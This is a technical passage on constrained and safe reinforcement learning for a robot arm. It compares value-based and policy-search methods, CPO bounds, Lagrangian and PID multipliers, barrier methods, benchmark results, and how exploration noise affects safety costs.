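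In the parameterised policy, the slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A step of 0.1 in θ therefore changes the expected cost by at most 0.025. At the limit, a step of 0.1 in the wrong direction raises the cost from 0.25 to about 0.27, and the learner can try to correct this small excess using the next batch of data.

The jump comes from the greedy rule, not from value functions themselves. A value-based method could instead choose fast with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(1−λ)/τ)), where τ sets how random the choice is. At τ = 0.1 and λ = 1.11, this gives the right probability of 25%, and an error of 0.02 in the estimate now changes the cost by about 0.04. But the same τ makes the agent somewhat random in every state, although the optimal policy needs randomness in at most one. A policy with its own parameters can be nearly deterministic in one state and random in another.

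### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often greedy actions change during deep reinforcement learning. They trained two value-based agents, DoubleDQN and a variant of R2D2, on 15 Atari games with three random seeds each. They took states from the agent's stored experience and counted those in which a single learning update had changed the highest-valued action.

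A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. An agent like DQN performs around ten million updates, so at this rate its greedy action changes about a million times in an average state. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000, compared with the measured figure of roughly one.

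The two agents differ in network size, batch size and most other design choices, so none of these seems to be essential. Schaul and colleagues also tested several explanations:

- Churn continued at a similar level when they fixed the data distribution, or trained on observed returns instead of the network's own estimates.
- It dropped dramatically when they replaced deep learning with a linear function in the late stages of training.
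- It also fell substantially with a method that artificially widens the gap between the best action and the others.

They concluded that the likely cause is noisy updates combined with a network in which each update can affect every state. Table-based Q-learning changes one estimate at a time, so each update can change the greedy action only in the state the agent has just visited.

Most of these changes did no visible harm. In Pong, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states after the agent had reached arguably optimal play and stopped improving. Many actions in these games have the same effect on the score, so switching between them makes no difference. Churn also helped the agents explore. DoubleDQN usually learned well without random actions (ε = 0) after a short initial phase, but its performance often collapsed when the researchers also removed most of the churn.

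Setting ε to zero therefore does not stop a deep Q-learning agent from trying new behaviour, and in a constrained learner that behaviour may be unsafe. When λ is close to the level that just meets the limit, fast and slow have nearly the same penalised value. Switching between them then barely affects the quantity that the learner maximises, but it moves the safety cost from 0 to 1. Tuning λ to meet the limit brings the learner towards this situation. This is an inference from the results of Schaul and colleagues, who recorded actions and game scores but not safety costs.

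Widening the gap between action values would be an awkward remedy here, since the best constrained policy may depend on a tie between actions. Letting an older copy of the network control the agent is more practical. Schaul and colleagues found that a copy updated about every 1,000 learning steps kept most of the exploration benefit. Engineers could check each copy's safety cost before letting it control a machine, although the policy might then change a lot from one copy to the next.

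It is less clear how much policy networks churn. Schaul and colleagues proposed that actor-critic methods might churn much less, because random policies change more smoothly and many of these methods penalise large changes, but their one preliminary result suggested that churn is high in some actor-critic agents too. A follow-up, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), extends the analysis to policy networks. It describes how an update on one batch of states changes the outputs of both value and policy networks in other states, and how churn in each network increases churn in the other.

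The bound of 0.025 in the example held because one parameter set one probability. In a deep network, small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in behaviour, so policy search needs a separate bound on how much the policy changes. The next section describes this bound.

### One safety method in both families

Chow and colleagues developed a method for value functions in 2018 and adapted it to policy gradients a year later. The changes they had to make show fairly directly how each type of method can apply a safety limit.

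The method borrows the Lyapunov function from control theory, where it usually stands for something like the energy of a system that gradually loses energy. Here it is a ceiling L(s) on the cost that the agent may still incur from state s onwards. The ceiling at the start of an episode is at most d. In every state, the policy must satisfy

expected cost now + expected ceiling in the next state ≤ L(s)

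If this holds in every state, the expected cost of the whole episode cannot exceed d, because each step lowers the ceiling by at least that step's expected cost. The limit on the whole policy thus becomes one test per state, the form a value-based method needs.

To build the ceiling, the 2018 method starts from a feasible policy. It calculates the policy's expected cost from each state, then spreads the unused part of the limit over the steps of the episode. In each state, it looks for the action probabilities that give the best value while passing the test. The resulting policy is the starting point for the next round.

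In the one-decision example, the starting policy could be "always slow", which leaves the full 0.25 unused. The test then allows the arm to move fast with a probability of up to 0.25, and the method finds the best policy in one round. It can do this because it solves a small linear program in each state instead of acting greedily, and the solution can be a random choice between actions.

The two-move example, with a limit of 0.5, is harder. If moving fast gave no reward at B, the method would set the probability of moving fast at A to 0.25 in the first round. It would then redistribute the unused allowance, raising that probability to 0.375, then 0.4375, and on towards 0.5. A fixed equal share for each move would have left it at 0.25. But if moving fast does give some reward at B, both moves use their full share in the first round. No allowance remains to redistribute, and no later test transfers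 any of B's share to A, so the method stays at a reward of 0.75 instead of 1.0.

This agrees with what Chow and colleagues prove. With a known environment, each new policy is feasible if the previous one was, and in one version of the algorithm performance never gets worse from one policy to the next. They guarantee an optimal policy only if the ceiling comes from a starting policy sufficiently close to the optimal one.

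For larger problems, the method adapts DQN. The agent learns separate networks for the main objective, the safety cost and the remaining length of the episode, and solves the linear program for a batch of states. It then trains another network to reproduce the resulting action probabilities. Even this value-based version stores a parameterised policy, because the agent can no longer choose an action simply by taking the one with the highest value.

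Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25-by-25 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while passing through obstacles at most one or five times on average, depending on the test. Learning began from a randomised policy, so the earliest behaviour was not necessarily safe, but once the agent had found a safe policy, all later policies remained safe. A version with a Lagrange multiplier often earned less reward and was more likely to exceed the limit during training, even after an extensive search for a good multiplier. These results are encouraging for constrained value-based learning, but they come only from a small grid with four directions of movement.

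The 2018 method's linear program has one unknown for each action, so it needs a finite list of actions, but the robot arm's motor voltages are continuous. Continuous states also create infinitely many tests to satisfy. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) replaced the linear program with a policy-gradient step and dealt with the tests in two ways.

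One version approximates each test by a linear condition on θ and then averages these conditions over the states that the agent has visited. If every step gets an equal share of the unused allowance, this average is the same constraint that Achiam and colleagues use in constrained policy optimization. The constraint then defines a region of parameter space again. Because the method no longer checks each state individually, the policy can offset more risk at A with less risk at B.

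The other version keeps a safety test in every state. The policy proposes an action, and a final layer makes the smallest change needed for the action to pass. A later section covers this technique.

Chow and colleagues compared both versions on simulated running, circling and collecting tasks. The version that corrected individual actions often learned faster and violated the limit less than the one that constrained θ. This counts against any simple claim that a limit works best on the parameters, since the per-state test did well inside policy search too. The comparison is not conclusive, though, because their stand-in for constrained policy optimization left out the search that shrinks an update when it would break the limit.

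They also found that training on data from the current policy usually controlled the cost better, while reusing older data made learning faster. In a simulated navigation task with a limit on collision energy, every algorithm they tried settled above the limit, which they attributed to approximation errors, randomness in the task and an overly strict limit. A policy trained in simulation later drove a real robot for 500 metres through an office, avoiding people and sometimes stopping when it found no clear path. This tested only the finished policy, so it does not show that training on the real robot would have been safe.

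### When the limit applies at every step

The case made so far for policy search depends on limits that average over many decisions. A state-wise constraint removes much of the advantage of policy search. If the arm must never hit anyone, and moving fast can cause a hit, then a policy that moves fast 25% of the time breaks the rule each time it does so. The best policy is to move slowly every time, and the greedy method finds it once a test removes the fast action from the list.

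The same reasoning works for longer tasks. In each state, one can remove every action that might cause a violation immediately or lead to a state with no safe action. The remaining actions define an ordinary decision problem without a cost limit, which has a deterministic optimal policy. Randomizing cannot improve on that policy, because a safe episode does not make up for an unsafe one.

A softmax policy is at a disadvantage here because it never gives an available action a probability of exactly zero. At θ = −5, the arm still moves fast about once in 150 decisions. Policy search needs another way to rule out fast movement, such as a restricted form of policy or a shield that replaces unsafe actions.

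Estimation errors are also easier to handle under a ban. With an average limit, actions can be exactly tied in value at the best policy, so a small error can change which one a greedy method picks. With a ban, the designer can block every action whose predicted risk is even moderately high, so that small errors rarely let a dangerous action through. This also blocks some harmless actions and lowers the reward.

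This advantage applies only if the rule covers every outcome. A limit on the *expected* cost at each step does not. If that limit is 0.25, the best policy is again to move fast a quarter of the time, and the greedy method faces the same tie. A per-state test also has to predict future costs, since an action that is harmless now may leave the arm moving too fast to stop when somebody steps in front of it. That prediction is a value function, so a policy-search method that enforces such a limit usually has to learn one as well.

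## Keeping each policy update within the limit

A parameterised policy can change gradually, but even a small change in its parameters can greatly increase its cost. The learner therefore has to predict the cost of each new policy before running it, using only data from running earlier ones.

### Judging a policy before running it

Suppose the robot arm has completed a hundred episodes, and the learner has candidate parameters θ for a new policy. The limit applies to the new policy's expected cost, J_C(θ). The learner could measure that cost by running the new policy, but the arm might hit somebody. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates it from the episodes recorded under the old policy.

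The standard approach reweights the records, so that an episode counts double if the new policy is twice as likely to produce it. To get an episode's weight, the learner divides the new policy's probability of each recorded action by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios together. This requires no model of the environment, because the transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out. But products of many ratios can become extreme. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A few episodes then dominate the estimate, and whether one of them includes a contact is largely luck.

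Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, cap the weights and put a confidence interval around the result. Their algorithm also needs a trusted baseline policy. Before running a candidate policy, it adds up cautious estimates of the returns from every episode so far and from the candidate. It runs the candidate only if the total is at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned in the same number of episodes, and otherwise runs the baseline. Daoudi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true total meets this condition after every episode if the policies overlap enough for the weights to be informative.

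This guarantee covers total reward, not cost, so good episodes can offset bad ones. At α = 0.1, after fifty episodes at the baseline's level, the agent can earn no reward in the next five and still meet the guarantee.

### A bound on the next policy's cost

Achiam and colleagues avoid weighting whole episodes. They start from an exact identity that uses the cost advantage A_C(s,a), which is the extra future cost of action a in state s compared with the old policy's average there:

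J_C(new) − J_C(old) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A_C(s,a)

The average is over the states and actions that occur under the new policy, with later ones discounted. The learner can calculate how likely the new policy is to take each action in a given state, but it would have to run that policy to find out how often each state occurs. Achiam and colleagues therefore use the old policy's states. The resulting estimate, called the surrogate cost, is accurate for very small policy changes and becomes less reliable as the changes grow.

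For example, suppose the arm can reach into a corner where somebody is working, and moving fast there causes a contact. The old policy reaches into the corner in 10% of episodes and moves fast in 10% of those, so 1% of episodes include a contact. The new policy doubles both probabilities, which raises the share to 4%. The surrogate predicts only 3%, because it adds one percentage point for the extra reaching and one for the extra speed to the original 1%. The estimate is too low because the effect of the extra speed is calculated as if the arm still reached into the corner in only 10% of episodes.

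Achiam and colleagues bound this error in three steps:

- In any state, the total variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the differences between their action probabilities. Raising the probability of moving fast from 25% to 32%, for example, is a distance of 0.07. If D is the average distance over the old policy's states, the two policies' state frequencies differ by at most 2γD/(1 − γ) in total.
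- Let ε be the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, whether positive or negative. Using the wrong states then changes the overall average by at most ε times the difference in state frequencies. The error in total cost can be 1/(1 − γ) times as large.
- A trust region keeps the average KL divergence, another measure of how much two policies differ, at or below δ. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then implies that D is at most √(δ/2).

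If the surrogate cost is within the limit d, these steps give

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The excess depends heavily on γ, because 1 − γ appears squared in the denominator. The table uses ε = 0.1, a cost of at most 1 per step, and δ = 0.01, the value Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Discount factor γ | Excess that the bound permits | Highest total cost possible |
|---|---|---|
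| 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 563 | 200 |

At γ = 0.9 the bound is useful, because a designer who needs the cost to stay below 5 could set d to 3.7. At γ = 0.99 the permitted excess is larger than the total cost of any policy, so the guarantee doesn't exclude any policy. Reducing the excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller if ε stayed the same, though ε usually shrinks too as the policies get closer. The experiments used γ = 0.995, where the guarantee is even weaker.

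Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update, which adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing it with the limit. If the initial policy is feasible, every later policy is too, and the expected return never falls. But they expected the steps to be too small in practice when γ is close to 1, so they replaced the added error with a trust region. With this change, a policy's cost may exceed the limit, but only by a bounded amount.

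Neither version suits a greedy policy. When the highest-valued action changes in a state, the total variation distance there jumps from 0 to 1 and the KL divergence becomes infinite, so no trust region can contain the change.

### Constrained policy optimization step by step

Even with the surrogate, finding the best policy in the trust region is impractical for a network with thousands of parameters. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) therefore solves an approximation. Each update has up to five steps:

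1. The agent runs the current policy. From this batch of data, the learner estimates how far the cost is above or below the limit, and how reward and cost respond to changes in θ.
2. The learner treats reward and cost as linear in θ and the KL divergence as quadratic. The trust region is then an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and a flat plane separates the points whose predicted cost is within the limit from the rest.
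3. To find the best point in the permitted part of the ellipsoid, the learner solves a dual problem. Its unknowns are one price for each cost limit and one for the trust region, instead of thousands of parameters. With a single limit, a formula gives both prices.
4. The learner checks the proposed policy on the recorded data without the linear approximation. It shortens the step until the surrogate cost is within the limit and the policy is inside the trust region. This is the line search.
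5. If no point in the trust region meets the limit, a recovery step replaces the third step. The learner ignores reward and reduces the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows.

An example with two parameters shows how the steps change near the limit. Suppose the trust region is a circle of radius 0.2. Raising the first parameter makes the arm faster, which adds equal amounts of reward and cost. Raising the second improves its grip, which adds just as much reward but no cost.

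| Current cost | Change in speed | Change in grip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 below the limit | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| 0.05 below the limit | +0.05 | +0.19 |
| 0.10 above the limit | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| 0.25 above the limit | −0.20 | 0 |

Far below the limit, each update improves the arm's speed and grip equally. Close to the limit, it mostly improves grip. The last row is a recovery step that still leaves the predicted cost 0.05 above the limit, so the arm has to run at least one more infeasible policy before getting back within the limit.

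The line search can only catch errors that show up in the surrogate. In the corner example, with a limit of 3%, it would accept the new policy because the predicted contact rate is exactly 3%, although the true rate is 4%.

Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin for such errors. They trained a small network to predict the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and added this probability to the cost. The limit then applied to a deliberately high estimate of the cost, which also gave the learner some warning of rare accidents.

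### What CPO achieved in simulation

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on three simulated bodies: a point moving on a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the agent earned the most reward by running around a wide circle, but the safe zone was narrower than that. In the Gather task, the point and the ant collected apples while avoiding bombs.

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with primal-dual training, which learns the constraint's multiplier gradually. They used the same trust-region steps for both, so the methods differed mainly in how they set the multiplier.

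CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of body and task, and almost exactly to it with the point. The primal-dual method usually satisfied the limit by the end but sometimes exceeded it during training. When the ant was learning to circle, the cost stayed approximately within the limit until around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

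"Constrained Policy Optimization" also tested agents trained with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of cost. With a penalty of 1, the circling ant maximised its reward but built up very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn reward. A designer would have had to find a suitable value between the two, if there was one, whereas CPO calculated its penalty from the data at every update.

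These results are much better than the bound guarantees, since at γ = 0.995 it permits almost any cost. They depended partly on careful engineering. For the ant and the humanoid, one setting for estimating cost advantages made the learner overestimate how its steps would affect cost, which led to unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues chose a better setting by trial and error. Most of their learning curves also show the cost with the safety margin included. In a separate comparison of the actual cost, CPO was nearly within the limit without the margin, and adding the margin removed almost all of the remaining excess.

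Estimating the cost this accurately takes many accidents. Each batch in the point's Gather task had 50,000 steps, or about 3,300 episodes. At the limit of 0.1 bombs per episode, the agent would hit around 330 bombs per update. That is enough to estimate the cost to within about 5%, but few factories would accept 330 contacts with people per update.

### Learning the price of cost

A primal-dual method alternates between two steps. The policy takes a step to increase reward minus λ times cost, and the multiplier λ then responds to the measured cost:

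λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The multiplier λ does not guarantee that each policy stays within the limit. It starts to rise only after the cost exceeds d, and it keeps rising until the cost drops back to d. By then λ is too high, so the policy becomes overcautious.

These swings can continue indefinitely. In the one-decision example, where the expected cost is the probability p of moving fast and the limit is 0.25, suppose that the gradients are exact, θ starts at −3, λ starts at 0, and both learn at the same, very slow rate. When p reaches 25%, λ is still 0, so p keeps rising until λ reaches 1, peaking at 49%. Then p falls to 12% before rising again, and the cycle repeats.

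The average over a full cycle is exactly 25%, because λ returns to its starting value. As with the patrolling robot, the limit therefore holds on average, but not at every update and not necessarily at the end. The oscillation never stops in this example because of the tie at λ = 1. In other tasks, one policy may still earn more reward at the right value of λ, which can damp the oscillation.

Stooke and colleagues (2020) borrowed the PID controller from control engineering. The multiplier rule is a form of integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. A PID controller adds a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how quickly the error is changing. In the one-decision example, adding any positive multiple of the current excess, p − 0.25, to the multiplier makes the swings die out, because the multiplier now rises as soon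 as the cost does.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) agree in *CSPO* that PID control reduces oscillation, but the extra terms add settings to tune. The method still responds only to costs that have already occurred. It can make violations smaller and shorter but does not guarantee that each new policy is feasible.

### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) does not use a multiplier. Before each update, it estimates every cost under the current policy. If all of them are within their limits plus a small tolerance, the policy takes a step to raise the reward. Otherwise, it takes a step to lower one of the excessive costs, ignoring reward. The method can therefore switch between the two immediately, whereas a multiplier may need many updates to rise and as many to fall.

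In the one-decision example, with exact cost estimates, steps of 0.1 in θ and no tolerance, p would climb to 25%, overshoot to at most 27% and then step back. This small overshoot would keep recurring because the method changes direction only after the cost exceeds the limit.

For problems small enough to fit in a table, Xu and colleagues prove that the lost reward and the excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, so a hundred times as many updates reduces both tenfold. With neural networks, a further error remains that shrinks as the networks get wider. They cite a primal-dual method whose excess cost shrinks only in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so the same increase in updates reduces it about threefold.

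The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check during training. It therefore covers the policy the designer deploys at the end, but not the policies that the arm ran before they failed the check. The method's advantage over the strict version of CPO is that it can start from an infeasible policy.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two cost limits. It kept the costs almost exactly at the limits and reached them much faster than a primal-dual method with a carefully tuned multiplier. It was also less sensitive to its settings. Both problems are much simpler than controlling a humanoid, so they give little evidence about how well switching works when cost estimates are poor.

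### Steps too small to cause harm

The methods so far predict the cost of a new policy or react to the cost of an old one. Another option is to limit each policy update so strictly that performance cannot get worse. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) do this for the expected return J(θ) in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*. They assume that the reward reflects every kind of harm, so if the first policy is safe and the return never falls, all later policies are safe too.

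They prove their result for what they call smoothing policies. In such a policy, changing θ alters the action probabilities smoothly, with limits on the rate of change that hold in every state. Two common policies qualify: the softmax policy for discrete actions and the Gaussian policy, which draws each motor command from a bell curve around a learned average. For these policies, the slope of J(θ) cannot change faster than a known rate L. With an exact gradient and step size α, this gives

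J(new) ≥ J(old) + α‖∇J‖² − ½α²L‖∇J‖²

The second term is the improvement a straight-line prediction would give, and the third is the most that curvature could take away. The guaranteed improvement is largest at α = 1/L. When the gradient is estimated, Papini and colleagues choose the step size and the number of episodes together to maximize the guaranteed improvement per episode. They use a step size of 1/(2L) and make the number of episodes inversely proportional to the squared norm of the estimated gradient. The return then improves at each update with high probability.

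These steps are extremely small. For a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 1, and rewards and state features of size at most 1, the formula of Papini and colleagues gives a step size of about 0.0004 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0000004 at γ = 0.99. As with the CPO bound, the guarantee gets much worse when distant consequences matter. Halving the standard deviation to make exploration less random also cuts the safe step to a quarter.

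The learner also needs more data as learning slows down. When the gradient becomes ten times smaller, the next update requires a hundred times as many episodes. The probability guarantee applies to each update separately, so if each has a 5% chance of failing, the guarantee alone does not rule out several failures in a hundred updates.

The assumption about reward is the larger problem for safety because enough extra reward can outweigh a contact, as with any fixed penalty. But the smoothness argument applies equally well to cost. Given a bound on how quickly the slope of J_C(θ) can change, the learner can choose a step short enough to keep the cost below d.

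A log barrier uses this idea. The learner maximises

J(θ) + μ log(d − J_C(θ))

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. This adds a penalty of μ/(d − J_C) per unit of cost, which rises before the limit is reached instead of afterwards. In the one-decision example with μ = 0.05, the penalty per unit is 0.25 when the arm moves fast 5% of the time, and 5 when it does so 24% of the time. Learning settles at 20%, which keeps a margin below the limit but loses some reward. A smaller μ would reduce this loss but make the penalty rise more abruptly.

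The barrier works only if the first policy is feasible, because the logarithm is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit. A single update can still jump past the limit, so the learner also has to restrict its step size. In the example, the slope of p is never more than 0.25, so when the cost is 0.05 below the limit, any step shorter than 0.2 in θ keeps the cost below the limit. If the learner also allows for error in its cost estimate, the limit holds at every update with high probability. Usmanova and colleagues have worked on log-barrier methods, and Ni and Kamgarpour have applied the idea to safe exploration in CMDPs.

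Safe steps with a log barrier come closest to the original aim of keeping every policy feasible during training. But the designer needs a feasible starting policy and a known limit on how fast the costs can change, and must accept very small steps.

### How the methods compare on shared tasks

CPO's advantage over learned multipliers did not extend to a wider set of tasks. In 2019 Ray and colleagues tested the standard algorithms on Safety Gym, OpenAI's benchmark of simulated robots that navigate around hazards. Policy gradients with a learned Lagrange multiplier controlled the cost better than CPO.

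CPO and primal-dual training probably handle repeated errors differently. CPO calculates a new multiplier at each update, so if it always slightly underestimates the cost, the cost can settle slightly above the limit. Primal-dual training learns its multiplier, which keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, whatever the cause. This multiplier accumulates past errors, which makes training oscillate but also corrects persistent mistakes.

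Belouadah and colleagues ran a larger comparison on Safety Gymnasium, a more recent benchmark, using the *OmniSafe* library. Each agent trained for ten million steps with five random seeds, under an average cost limit of 25 per episode. The table shows the costs of six methods over the last 100 of 500 training epochs. PPO-Lag is PPO with a learned multiplier. C-TRPO, published by Milosevic and colleagues in 2025, uses a barrier to reshape CPO's trust region so that the region contains only safe policies.

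| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | PID control | CPO | C-TRPO | Log barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 23.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 34.7 |
| Car, goal | 24.0 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 27.4 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Point, buttons | 24.4 | 24.1 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 28.6 |
| Point, goal | 23.7 | 22.0 | 25.1 | 26.9 | 24.8 | 27.5 |
| Ant, speed limit | 24.5 | 24.3 | 25.3 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 26.6 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 18.0 | 25.5 | 26.4 | 18.3 | 15.9 | 30.4 |

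On the four navigation tasks, PPO-Lag's average cost was 24.7 and CPO's was 28.2, which agrees with the 2019 finding. On the two walking tasks, CPO's cost was well below the limit, while PPO-Lag's stayed close to it and slightly exceeded it with the humanoid. CPO's linear prediction may be less accurate when entering a hazard adds cost suddenly than when cost depends on running speed, which could explain why the ranking differs between tasks.

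The other results show that a method's design guarantees little once neural networks and sampling errors are involved. C-TRPO exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, although its trust region is supposed to exclude unsafe policies. The log-barrier method, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, finished above the limit on eight of the nine tasks in the full comparison. PID control kept the cost near 25 on both goal tasks but earned a reward of only about 6, compared with 19 to 28 for the other five methods.

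Belouadah and colleagues propose constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), a primal-dual method with an additional correction that applies only when the cost is above the limit d. The correction is based on the shortest step that would bring the cost back to d if the cost were linear in θ. The length of that step is the excess cost divided by the steepness of the cost, so the correction is smaller where the cost is more sensitive to θ.

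In the one-decision example, suppose the arm moves fast 30% of the time. The excess is 0.05 and the slope is 0.21, so the shortest step lowers θ by 0.24, which brings p back to about 25%. Because its estimates of the excess and slope are noisy, CSPO adds only a fraction of this correction to the multiplier's usual effect. This lets the policy respond before the multiplier has fully adjusted.

CSPO's final cost was within the limit on all nine tasks. On most tasks, it also earned the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. One exception was a simulated cheetah, which earned about 2,000 when trained with CSPO and about 2,800 with PID control within the same limit. Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO and chose its correction strength separately for navigation and walking tasks, so an independent comparison would be useful.

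The CSPO experiments also measured safety during training, which final costs do not show. On the point's goal task, CSPO took an average of 3.1 epochs to get back within the limit after a violation, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lag. It also had fewer violations, about 66 compared with 112. On the point's button task, it recovered faster than PPO-Lag but had more violations, 104 compared with 83. A method that maximizes reward within the limit will stay close to the limit, so ordinary variation between batches will often push the cost over.

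An epoch in these experiments is 20,000 steps, which would take a physical arm about 17 minutes at twenty steps per second. At that rate, an average violation on the point's goal task would last 52 minutes with CSPO and almost two hours with PPO-Lag.

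## How exploration noise enters the policy

A policy-gradient method explores by sampling actions from a stochastic policy, and the form of that policy determines how the actions vary. The expected cost J_C(θ) therefore includes any harm that exploration causes, so the learner has to leave enough margin below the cost limit to cover it.

### Two places to add noise

For continuous commands, the usual choice is the Gaussian policy, which adds fresh noise to a learned average command μ(s;θ):

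a = μ(s;θ) + ε, with a new ε from N(0, σ²) at every step

Deisenroth and colleagues call this exploration in action space. The alternative is exploration in parameter space, where the learner adds noise to the parameters, usually once per episode:

a = μ(s;θ′), where θ′ = θ + ε, with a new ε from N(0, σ²) at the start of each episode

Within an episode the arm then follows a fixed, deterministic policy, but each episode has a slightly different one. The method learns the centre θ of the distribution from which it draws these policies. The REINFORCE update becomes

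θ ← θ + α G (θ′ − θ)/σ²

so a good episode moves the centre towards the parameters that produced it. A limit on expected cost now applies to the average over all the policies that the learner might draw, and a single draw can exceed it badly.

### One draw or a hundred

Suppose a motor command above some threshold is unsafe, and the average command stays two standard deviations below it. Each draw of the noise then has a 2.3% chance of pushing the command over the threshold. Over an episode of 100 steps, the chance of an unsafe command depends heavily on when the noise is drawn. The second column treats parameter noise as one constant offset, although in practice the offset varies with the state.

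| | Fresh noise at every step | One offset per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with any unsafe step | 90% | 2.3% |
| Unsafe steps in such an episode | 2.5 on average | 100 |
| Unsafe steps per episode overall | 2.3 on average | 2.3 on average |

A limit on expected cost treats the single offset and fresh noise as equal. If the first crossing causes the harm, as when the arm hits someone, the single offset is far better. With fresh noise, the average command would have to stay 3.5 standard deviations below the threshold to keep crossings to the same 2.3% of episodes.

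If harm builds up over consecutive steps, as when a motor overheats, drawing fresh noise at each step is better, because only about 5% of episodes then have two or more unsafe steps in a row.

The ranking can also reverse when the limit applies to the arm's position. Suppose each command moves the arm a short distance, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 mm. If the noise is drawn fresh at each step, the errors mostly cancel, and after 100 steps the final position has a standard deviation of 10 mm. With a constant offset the errors add up, and the standard deviation is 100 mm. If somebody stands 50 mm beyond the planned endpoint, the arm reaches them in 31% of episodes with a constant offset and almost never with fresh noise. A policy that corrects its position as it moves would reduce both kinds of error.

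Deisenroth and colleagues argue that noise redrawn at every time step teaches the learner little, because the robot's dynamics smooth out rapid changes. A sustained offset is more informative because it takes the arm somewhere new, but this can also make it more dangerous.

### Random actions in value-based methods

An ε-greedy method draws its random actions from all the available actions, regardless of its current behaviour. Suppose the arm has ten speeds and only the fastest is unsafe. At ε = 0.1, a random draw selects the fastest speed in 1% of steps, so at least 63% of 100-step episodes include an unsafe step, whether the greedy policy prefers the second-slowest speed or the second-fastest. A Gaussian policy explores around its average command, so the learner can make exploration safer by lowering that average. Moving it from two to four standard deviations below the safety threshold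 cuts the risk per step from 2.3% to 0.003%.

Q-learning's target uses the best next action, so a cost estimate learned this way also omits accidents caused by exploration. Sarsa includes them because its target uses the action the agent actually takes next.

A short list of actions still helps, as it does under a state-wise constraint, because the method can exclude speeds that the designer knows are unsafe when it picks actions at random. A Gaussian samples from a continuous range, so there is no list to remove those speeds from.

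### Jerky motion and wear

Noise drawn afresh at each step can damage a machine even when every command is within range. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) trained the flexible neck of a humanoid robot, which four tendons pull into position. The controller changed the force on each tendon 30 times a second and kept it between 10 and 40 newtons. The researchers still had to stop their first run early because the rapid changes were rubbing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken the tendons.

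Their solution builds on state-dependent exploration, an older compromise between action noise and parameter noise. The learner draws a random function of the state and adds its output to the command:

a = μ(s;θ) + w·z(s), with random weights w and state features z(s)

The same state always gets the same offset until the next draw of w. The original method drew w once per episode, which limits exploration when episodes are long. Raffin and colleagues redraw w every few steps and take the features from the last hidden layer of the policy network.

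They compared several kinds of noise on four simulated walking bodies, using soft actor-critic and ten runs of a million steps for each combination. Their measure of jerkiness is the average squared change between successive commands, on a scale from 0 for a constant command to 100 for a jump across the whole range at every step. These are averages over the four bodies:

| Noise during training | Return | Jerkiness |
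|---|---|---|
| None | 2,260 | 2.1 |
| Fresh at every step | 2,762 | 4.3 |
| On the parameters | 2,527 | 2.3 |
| State-dependent, new every 8 steps | 2,824 | 3.2 |
| State-dependent, new every 64 steps | 2,733 | 2.8 |
| State-dependent, new every episode | 2,639 | 2.4 |

Redrawing the noise every eight steps reduced jerkiness by a quarter compared with drawing fresh noise at every step, without lowering the average return. Parameter noise nearly halved jerkiness but also lowered the average return, mostly because of poor results on one body, the one-legged hopper. Averaging returns across different bodies is crude, and jerkiness is only a proxy for wear.

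The test on the real neck is more persuasive. After two hours of training with state-dependent exploration, the policy followed a test path with average errors below 3 mm and 3 degrees, about as accurately as an existing controller based on a physical model. A policy trained with fresh noise and a smoothing filter was equally accurate but moved much more jerkily.

State-dependent noise can also be smaller where mistakes matter more. Suppose the policy sets the arm's speed to a parameter times the distance to the nearest person. Changing that parameter by 0.1 per second changes the speed by 0.1 metres per second when the person is a metre away, but by 0.01 metres per second at ten centimetres. Fresh action noise of a fixed size is equally large at both distances.

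Deisenroth and colleagues still see a benefit in fresh noise. It smooths the expected return as a function of the parameters, which in their experience sometimes helps policy search avoid poor local optima.

### Keeping commands within a range

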